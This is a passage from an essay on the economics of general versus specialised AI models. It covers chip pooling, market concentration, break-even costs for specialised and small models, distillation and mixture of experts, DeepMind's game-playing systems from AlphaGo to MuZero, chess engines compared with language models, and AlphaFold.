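A more serious problem for the argument is that different models can share chips too. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Alibaba Cloud's marketplace of models. The paper shows that demand there is highly skewed, so chips reserved for a rarely used model would sit idle most of the time. In a trial lasting several months, the system cut the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*.

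Any large cloud company can therefore get much of the saving from pooling, whether it runs one model or hundreds. A single model still has one advantage, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and it can spread that work over many requests only if they all use the same weights.

### Skills, data, tests and suppliers

Economists call savings from producing several things together *economies of scope*. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of a language model that can both plan holidays and find errors in computer code. The paper also applies the term to a company that can build several models more cheaply than several companies could build one each. This second kind of saving would favour large companies even if every model they sold were specialised.

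Adaptation is cheap mainly because skills transfer between tasks. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), it is fairly simple to fine-tune a general model for one domain, but a specialised model often loses the skills it had when developers try to broaden it with unrelated data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company that doesn't know which tasks it will want to automate next year therefore has a good reason to start with a general model, even if a specialised one would be cheaper for its current task.

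User data could give a popular model a growing lead, since people's questions and reactions can become training material. Vipra and Korinek considered this a minor effect compared with the economies of scale in training, and their 2024 revision says that user data is not the main source of improvement. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) mathematically model a market in which a better product attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. This market tips towards a single winner only if companies learn from new data faster than old data loses its value. Otherwise, several similar companies can coexist. The result is not evidence that the real market meets this condition.

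A company that builds a product on one model also learns where that model fails and how best to instruct it, and some of this knowledge is useless with any other model. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, this experience makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt later, so a developer may charge a low fee at first to keep the customer. The experience would also give the customer a reason to use the same family for its next task. The effect is weaker if the experience carries over to competitors' models, which is plausible when they all take instructions in ordinary English.

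Using one model for many tasks also spreads the cost of safety testing. A developer can check once whether a base model will help someone make a weapon, and everyone who builds on that model benefits, although any fault the tests miss also reaches all of them. But *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) argues that no amount of general testing can show that an application works in a particular business, because that depends on private information and goals the base model has never encountered. Errors also build up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete four steps correctly 66% of the time.

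Each application therefore needs its own tests, whichever model it uses. Benthall and Clark, who both work for an AI governance company, add that good tests may make the large model unnecessary, because a company that has specified exactly what a job requires can look for the simplest model that passes.

Finally, many customers prefer to deal with one supplier. Vipra and Korinek point out that bundling saves customers from searching and makes it easier to use related products together. This helps a company that sells many AI services, but its customers may not know or care whether one model provides them all.

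### From expected monopoly to competition

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning one company could serve it more cheaply than several. They reasoned that training a model was expensive, running it for more users was cheap, and the same model could serve many industries. OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4 at the time.

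The 2024 revision describes a very different market. By then, sixteen labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place among the labs in a popular ranking 17 months after its founding, so a well-funded newcomer could evidently still afford to enter the market.

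Competition has continued to grow since. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper classes the latest figure as moderately concentrated, which was correct under the 2010 US merger guidelines, but the 2023 guidelines class markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market.

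High training costs led to a small group of suppliers instead of a monopoly because the market was growing too. Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and a competitive model costs $2 billion a year to develop. Then at most five companies can break even. If both figures triple, the maximum is still five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the market or training costs would grow faster. They also noted that prices in 2024 barely covered running costs, and compared the situation to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until only one or a few were left.

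Models with public weights add to the competition. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that these models cost about 90% less to use than comparable closed ones. Barnett was right that few companies would supply the leading base models, but customers have had more choice than they would under a natural monopoly.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

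The formula for training costs leaves out the cost of each request, which is lower for specialised models. A general model carries its knowledge of chemistry and poetry even when it is only used to sort emails. It may also reason at length about a question that a specialised model has learned to answer directly. Barnett expected companies to adapt a general model and then compress it as far as the job allowed. A translation model could probably be much smaller than a general one, while a model doing a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible.

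Let *Q* be the number of tokens a task uses, *c*<sub>g</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub> the costs per token of the general and specialised models, and *S* the cost of building and maintaining the specialised one. It pays for itself when

*Q* · (*c*<sub>g</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>) > *S*.

If the general model costs $10 per million tokens, the specialised one costs $1, and *S* is $900,000, the specialised model saves the company $9 per million tokens and breaks even at 100 billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per request, that is 50 million requests, or about 137,000 a day for a year. A large customer-service operation might reach this volume, but most companies' internal tools would not.

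The calculation assumes that both models do the job equally well, but a small difference in quality can easily outweigh a much lower price. If the specialised model fails on one more request in every thousand, it produces 50,000 extra failures by the time it reaches the threshold. If each failure costs $20 to fix, the extra failures cost $1 million, which is more than the company has saved.

The result also depends on which general model the company would otherwise use. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists the June 2026 prices of 67 models, and they vary enormously. The table below keeps the specialised model at $1 per million tokens and *S* at $900,000, and for simplicity counts only output tokens.

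| General alternative | Price per million output tokens | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | 31 billion tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 37.5 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | 225 billion |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | $1.50 | 1,800 billion |

A specialised model's cost is best compared with that of the cheapest general model that can do the job. A company with a routine task might not need GPT-5.5, and although a specialised model looks cheap next to GPT-5.5, the case for it is often much weaker against a cheaper general model.

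Falling prices further weaken the case for specialising. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If the general model in the first example drops from $10 to $4 while the company is building its specialised one, the break-even volume triples to 300 billion tokens. A new general model may also do the job better than the specialised one. Zhang and Zhang describe a related problem, the "wrapper trap", in which improvements in foundation models can replace the software that other companies have built around them. A company that specialises may therefore have only a short time to recover what it spent.

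### Small and domain-specific models

The best-known case for specialising anyway is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia. They define a small model as one that can run on a consumer device quickly enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their central observation is that agents use language models for a lot of repetitive work. An agent may ask a model thousands of times to extract a date or fill in a request to another program. Each of these tasks uses a tiny part of a large model's abilities, and a small model can be fine-tuned to give answers in the exact format required.

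According to Belcak and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, measured by delay, energy and computation. They also propose a way to replace the large model gradually:

1. Record the requests that the agent sends to the large model, and the answers.
2. Remove private information and collect between 10,000 and 100,000 examples.
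3. Group similar requests together to find tasks that come up often.
4. Choose a small model for each of these tasks and fine-tune it on the examples.
5. Repeat the process as the agent's work changes.

The large model stays available for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning. This is a sensible way to apply the break-even formula, because the records show a task's volume before anyone pays to specialise.

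Belcak and colleagues claim too much, however, when they call small models "necessarily" more economical for most of an agent's requests. They later concede that specialised models are harder to keep fully used, that running one's own service requires staff and equipment, and that the "jury is still out" on whether centralised general models will be cheaper overall. In the pooling example, separate systems used 40% of their chips on average and the pool used 87%. If the small model ran at 40% and the general model at 87%, a tenfold cost advantage for the small model would shrink to less than fivefold. That advantage would still be large, but the task would need enough volume for the savings to cover *S*.

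It is harder than usual to tell which conclusion would benefit Nvidia commercially. The company sells the chips that run large models in data centres, and would lose some sales if customers needed less computation for the same work. But it also sells chips for personal computers, and the paper recommends Nvidia software for running small models. Cheaper AI might also lead people to use much more of it. Belcak and colleagues say the views in the paper are their own.

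Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, go further and propose replacing the single general model with a group of domain-specific ones. Experts in each field would set out its concepts and rules explicitly, for example as a map of how drugs, genes and diseases are related. Software would generate training problems from this map, and a small model would learn to reason by solving them. A small general model would split users' questions into parts and send each to the right specialist model. A question about a new drug might go to both a biochemistry model and a legal one.

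The argument for small models is partly about quality and partly about cost. Belova and colleagues believe that general models reason deeply only in fields that already have precise rules, like mathematics and programming, and that other fields need similar foundations. Running a popular model also now uses more energy than training it, so activating only the relevant small models could save a great deal.

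The weakness of this plan is in *S*, because somebody has to build and update a map of concepts for every field, and the cost grows with the number of fields. The plan would be most attractive in medicine or engineering, where good maps already exist and many people ask similar kinds of questions. For thousands of fields with few users each, it would bring back the duplicated effort that Barnett objected to. It also depends on a small general model to interpret each question and route it.

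### Distillation and mixture of experts

*Distillation* makes small models better and cheaper to build. Developers give a large model, the teacher, a set of questions and train a small model to imitate its answers. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used its R1 model this way to train several much smaller ones. For a company with a narrow task, distillation reduces *S* because the teacher can write examples that experts would otherwise have to write.

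Distillation also makes general models cheaper. Labs can distil their own models into smaller ones that still handle many kinds of task, which reduces *c*<sub>g</sub> and leaves less reason to specialise. Whether the small model is specialised or general, somebody has to train the large model first, so even a market full of small models could depend on a few expensive ones.

Another way to reduce running costs is to build a large model that uses only part of itself at a time. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain several smaller networks called experts, and a selection mechanism activates only a few of them for each token. The computation per token depends mostly on the active part, so the model can store far more knowledge without a proportional increase in computation.

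*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) lists June 2025 prices from one provider that suggest how much can be saved by activating only some of a model's parameters for each token. Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, cost $3 per million output tokens. Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model, activates only about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.88. A version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters cost $0.90, slightly more than Qwen3, which has over three times as many parameters.

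*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* credits the same design for a 63-fold gap in training costs between Chinese providers and their rivals, on the grounds that the price of computation did not differ significantly between regions. That isn't enough to show that the design explains the gap, which could also reflect differences in model size, training data, or which costs each company reports.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the argument for separate specialised models, because they let a general model use only part of its network for each token. But they still need enough memory to hold all the experts, so they are best suited to large services with a steady stream of requests. A small model remains the better choice for a phone, or for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

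### One base model, several deployed models

When training and running costs are both counted, a general model can be cheaper for some of a company's tasks and specialised models cheaper for others. Suppose a company has a hundred tasks and the same model costs as in the first break-even example. Ninety-five of the tasks use 1 billion tokens a year each, and the other five use 1,000 billion each. A specialised model for one of the smaller tasks would cost $900,000 and save only $9,000 a year, so the company uses the general model for all ninety-five. For each of the larger tasks, the saving is $9 million a year, so the company builds five specialised models, perhaps by fine-tuning smaller versions of the same base model.

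The company now runs one general model and five specialised ones. The general model handles 95% of the tasks, but the specialised models process 98% of the tokens, so which kind appears dominant depends on whether you count tasks or tokens. If all six were built from the same base model, the lab that trained it contributes to all of this work.

Sharing a base model makes sense when pretraining is expensive, adaptation is cheap, and the tasks need much of the same knowledge. This is true of most work with language, but less so of tasks that depend on unusual data, such as controlling a particular machine. Whether to run the base model itself for every task is a separate decision. A single general model is better when there are many small tasks, when they change often, or when mistakes are expensive, while a specialised one is better when a task is large, stable and easy to check.

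According to *DBES* (2026), a study of specialisation inside mixture-of-experts models, applications often start with a general model and specialise it later to meet a particular industry's standards. This may not require new weights. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents bid for parts of a financial research job. One agent could use all four tools, but it did not dominate the market because agents with narrower instructions often outbid it. The narrower agents specialised in what they looked for and when they stepped in, and a developer can arrange that by giving one model several sets of instructions.

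Agents are likely to increase the use of both general and small specialised models. Zhang and Zhang argue that as prices fall, companies will design agents that reason for longer and use more tools, so total spending on computation will rise. Many of the extra requests will be repetitive ones that Belcak and colleagues want to give to small models. It is much harder to build a specialised model for deciding what to do next, or what to do when a step fails, because the situations vary so much.

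## AlphaGo to MuZero: one method for many games

People often cite the game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2016 and 2019 as early steps towards general AI. These programs share a training procedure but not a base model. Each new program worked without something that people had supplied to the previous one.

| Program | Learned from human games | Used the symmetry of the Go board | Planned with the real rules | Games |
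|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

### Doing without human games

A typical Go position offers about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow its search. One network learned from 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, and its predictions were right 57% of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and another network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October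 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained without any human games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48.

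DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but added human data and hand-made features. Human examples gave a program a faster start, but in these experiments they seem to have limited its later progress.

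AlphaZero also dropped the parts of AlphaGo Zero's method that were specific to Go. A Go position is worth the same if you rotate or reflect the board, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training positions out of each one. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero also had to allow for draws, which are common in chess. It used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration and the schedule for adjusting the weights.

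### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's training repeats a loop:

1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move, along with an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores what could happen next. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried, gets the network's estimate for each new position it reaches, and averages those estimates. In training it does this 800 times per move.
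3. The program chooses its move in proportion to how often the search tried each one. These proportions, π, are usually better than the network's first suggestions because they take later moves into account.
4. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1.
5. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The updated network plays the next games.

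The quantity that step 5 reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 480 of its 800 simulations on it. Then π is 60%, and training pushes the 10% upwards. If the network had also estimated the result at +0.2 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for positions like that one. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

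Nothing in the loop is specific to one game. People still had to supply the rules, which the search uses to work out the position after each move, and a way to represent the board and moves as numbers.

### The matches, and the complaint about the first one

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the first AlphaZero results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

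Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" in a comment that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it save time for critical positions, but the match gave both programs exactly one minute per move. It also used a year-old version of Stockfish with far too little memory for the number of processor threads it was running. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought it highly misleading to say that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in only four hours, given the enormous amount of hardware it used in that time.

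*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, presented the full evaluation a year later and addressed several of these objections. The time control was now three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its championship.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
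|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 champion | won 91.2% | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% | 13 days |

During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games while 16 newer ones updated the network. AlphaZero also beat a more recent version of Stockfish and a version that used a strong library of openings.

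Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57%. The hardware was still unequal because Stockfish can't run on the chips AlphaZero uses, but AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The Go result also needs qualifying, because AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40.

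The argument over match conditions concerns how good AlphaZero was at chess, and has little bearing on generality or agency. Even if AlphaZero had only drawn with Stockfish, one procedure would still have equalled the best programs in three quite different games. Earlier programs that could play many games had been fairly weak at all of them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong".

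### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs an exact model of what each move leads to, which is rarely available outside games. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict the effects of its actions instead. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any immediate reward. A third uses the numbers to suggest actions and estimate the eventual result. The search looks ahead through these predicted sets of numbers without using the game's rules.

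The numbers MuZero uses to represent a game only have to give accurate predictions of rewards, results and good actions, so the network can ignore anything on the screen that makes no difference to play. They don't have to describe the board in a way a person could read.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier system in 42 of them. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Searching more than about 100 steps per move brought no further improvement, and MuZero played well even with almost no search.

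MuZero's learned model removed the need for a simulator during planning, but the system still needed extensive practice. It used 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, which at 60 frames a second is more than ten years of continuous play. That much practice is impossible for a task like a company merger, which can't be run thousands of times to find out which version works best. Schrittwieser and colleagues also did not test MuZero on games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model predicts a single outcome for each action, with no allowance for chance.

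### One network per game, and one network for 604 tasks

AlphaZero used separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each trained from random weights, so nothing it learned about one game helped it with another. The chess network couldn't process a shogi position because its input has 119 layers of board information, while shogi needs 362. Its output covers 4,672 possible moves, compared with 11,259 for shogi.

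In Barnett's cost formula, every new game incurs the full cost of a separate model, *d*, because there is no shared base to adapt. DeepMind saved its researchers the effort of designing a new program each time. This is closer to Drexler's picture than to a general model, since one development process produces narrow systems on demand. DeepMind's own account, *AlphaZero*, says that systems that master a skill often fail on slightly modified tasks. It calls this a major unsolved problem and presents AlphaZero as only a step towards solving it.

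In 2022 DeepMind tried the alternative with Gato, which uses one network with one set of weights for many tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports training it on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted all the data, from words to button presses and joint movements, into a single kind of sequence. Gato learned by predicting the right outputs in recorded examples rather than by trial and error.

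Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the specialised agents whose play it had imitated were still better. MuZero, which used a new network for each game, played far better than Gato. Gato showed that one network could hold hundreds of unrelated skills, but at that size and date it performed considerably worse than specialised agents.

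*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms. The network learned 240 tasks, and researchers then adapted it to 13 more using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each. The adapted versions practised and produced extra data for the next round of general training. Later tasks built on earlier ones, a form of sharing that AlphaZero lacked.

By late 2025, DeepMind was building its game-playing agents on a foundation model. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini, Google's general model, to act in three-dimensional video games. A user can give the agent a goal in ordinary language, and it can carry out instructions in games it did not train on. It closed much of the gap between earlier agents and human players. It can also improve by practicing in a new game, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. Like other agents built on foundation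 models, SIMA 2 learned to act after pretraining, whereas AlphaZero learned entirely by playing.

Ordinary language models can now also play several games with the same weights. Game Arena, a platform run by DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, tests them on chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing. Gemini 3 models led all of its rankings in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. AlphaZero could not have played all three games, but the rankings compare language models only with one another, not with the best dedicated programs.

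### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the usual generalisation from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods built around human knowledge. In his account, building in expertise helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then progress stalls, computing gets cheaper, and someone does better with more search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. AlphaGo Zero's wins over its predecessors fit the pattern very well.

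Sutton's argument is about methods, though people often take the essay to mean that general models will replace specialised ones. One of his examples, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, ran on special hardware and played nothing but chess. You could accept everything in the essay and still expect a world of specialised systems, each trained by a general method with a great deal of computing. The case for a general model needs a further premise, that one network learns many tasks better or more cheaply than separate networks do.

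The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted the lesson even as a claim about methods, replying in *A Better Lesson* that people still design a lot of structure into learning systems. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object is the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaZero uses this type of network, and its designers laid out the inputs and outputs to match the board. I think Sutton's view fits games better than Brooks's, since game-playing systems came to use less and less built-in knowledge, though they always used some.

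### Chess engines against language models

Chess is a good test of whether general models make specialised ones unnecessary, because specialised chess programs are so strong. Stockfish's developers eventually replaced its handcrafted evaluation rules with a neural network, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) recount in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Sutton was right about the rules, but their replacement was also built specifically for chess.

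Bhaskar and colleagues also rated several language models by having each play 32 games against engines of varying strength. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%, and can be compared with those of players on the website Lichess.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela chess network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
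| QUEEN (a language model joined to the Leela network) | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The Leela network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. It is rated 786 points above Gemini, so Gemini's expected score against it is 1/(1 + 10^(786/400)), or about 1%. The ratings are rough because they are based on so few games, and newer general models may do better, but the gap is very wide. A full engine, which also uses search, would be even stronger than the network.

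The difference in computation is even larger. A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Leela's network has 240 million parameters and treats the board as 64 tokens, one per square, so choosing a move takes about 31 billion operations. A language model that used 50 billion parameters for each token and reasoned for 5,000 tokens before moving would need 500 trillion operations, about 16,000 times as many, to choose a much worse move.

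General models seem to be improving quickly. Of the models rated in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 was better than the average Chess.com player, who is rated 611. It's hard to say how fast they have improved, because the rating scales differ and the set-up matters a lot. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same paper trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2630. The kind of network used for language can evidently play at grandmaster level, so general models are probably weaker because they haven't had enough training on chess.

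Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a small general language model to the Leela chess network. They trained the connection by asking questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then used a version of AlphaZero's training loop that works with written explanations. QUEEN explains the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model combines these into an explanation of the current position, and QUEEN trains on the result. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

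QUEEN's strength depends on the specialised Leela network inside it. When the researchers replaced that network with a written list of pieces, the model's rating at the start of this process was 514 instead of 1782, and it lost every game. QUEEN is also almost 300 points weaker than the network alone. In return, users get an explanation, but GPT-5.6 Sol handles chess concepts better, at least when GPT-5.6 Sol is also the judge.

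A general model doesn't need to be good at chess if it can run Stockfish. The sensible product for a customer who just wants strong moves is a general model that passes the position to a chess engine, which costs almost nothing to use. This fits Drexler's later view that general models supply the breadth while leading applications still use several models. It only works for tasks where somebody has already built the engine, and few tasks have had as much attention as chess.

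### Learning by playing, advising afterwards

The evidence on agency is strongest for Branwen's claim about learning by acting. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games it played against itself, became a much better player than the network of the same design trained on human games. Planning also improved play. The network trained for 40 days had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it searched first.

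Games suit this kind of learning unusually well, though, because a program can practise quickly, its mistakes do no harm, and the result is always clear. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. Running a hospital is very different, since mistakes can harm patients, but some other fields are close to games. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a proof, and DeepMind's AlphaProof learns in a similar way.

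A system that learned by acting does not have to act once it is trained. AlphaZero can show a person the move it selects instead of playing it, and professional chess players wanted to use it this way. When Doggers asked grandmasters in 2017 what sole access to AlphaZero would be worth, Sergey Karjakin suggested $100,000 and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave at least seven figures. They would have used it to prepare for tournaments, as they already used Stockfish. It would have been a tool in Karnofsky's sense. But the players had to make their own moves because the rules of human chess require it, and no such rule requires a trading firm to have a person make its trades.

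## AlphaFold and other narrow scientific systems

AlphaZero's designers removed whatever was specific to one game, but the AlphaFold team, also at DeepMind, built a network around one scientific problem, the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 they knew the sequences of billions of proteins but the shapes of only about 100,000.

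### From a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough version, which takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. Ordinary search software first finds similar sequences in databases, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up. The aligned sequences hold clues to the protein's shape because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close together. The software also supplies the structures of a few related proteins, if any are known.

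The larger part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and describes how the two are related in space. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks uses one table to improve the other. The Evoformer also processes positions in threes. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network isn't given this rule, but its designers arranged the calculation so that two sides of each triangle help update the third.

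The rest of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The chain can break while the pieces move, which makes it easier to adjust every part at once. The whole network then runs three more times on its own output. The network also estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

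AlphaFold learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its developers then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of real and predicted structures. A training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, far less computation than pretraining a foundation model requires.

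AlphaFold became famous through CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction held every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures other groups are still determining in the laboratory, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy improved slowly until 2016 and that difficult proteins remained intractable. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than the other entries.

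| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Overall ranking score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

To calculate the error, assessors lay the prediction over the real structure, leave out the worst-fitting 5% of the chain, and take the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so half of AlphaFold's backbone predictions were off by less than an atom's width. The ranking scores, which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* quotes from the contest's website, sum performance over all the proteins.

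AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative in the training data, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. It did much worse when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, or when a protein's shape depended mostly on contact with other proteins.

### Why a tool was enough

AlphaFold is one of the most useful AI systems anyone has built, though it can't suggest which protein might be behind a disease or what experiment to run next. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and presents AlphaFold's predicted structures for almost all of those proteins. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, run by Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute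 (EMBL-EBI), now gives free access to more than 260 million predictions. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

A narrow tool was sufficient for predicting protein structures partly because the task always has the same form. AlphaFold takes an amino acid sequence and returns atomic coordinates, so it doesn't need to interpret a user's request.

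AlphaFold also drew on a great deal of public data. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits its success partly to decades of experimental work on protein structures, which other people had paid for. Sequence databases mattered too. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections that include proteins from soil and seawater, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Removing either one alone lowered accuracy by less than a point.

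Everyone in the field accepted CASP's blind test as the measure of success, so researchers could tell which ideas worked without arguing about what counted as progress.

Finally, the users were scientists who could act on the answer themselves. Some use a predicted structure to interpret their own X-ray or microscope data. Branwen's argument about slow human overseers has little force here, because the experiments take much longer than the thinking. Suppose AlphaFold takes a minute, a biologist spends a day deciding how to use the prediction, and the experiment takes three months. Replacing the biologist with an instant agent would shorten the process by about 1%. The agent would save a much larger share of the time if robots did the experiment in an afternoon.

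### Wider models inside one science

AlphaFold's successors have become more general, though only within biology. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including possible drugs. Researchers previously used a different tool for each kind of interaction. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the single model did substantially better than the specialised tools in all but one category. It was also better than its predecessors at predicting the structures of proteins alone.

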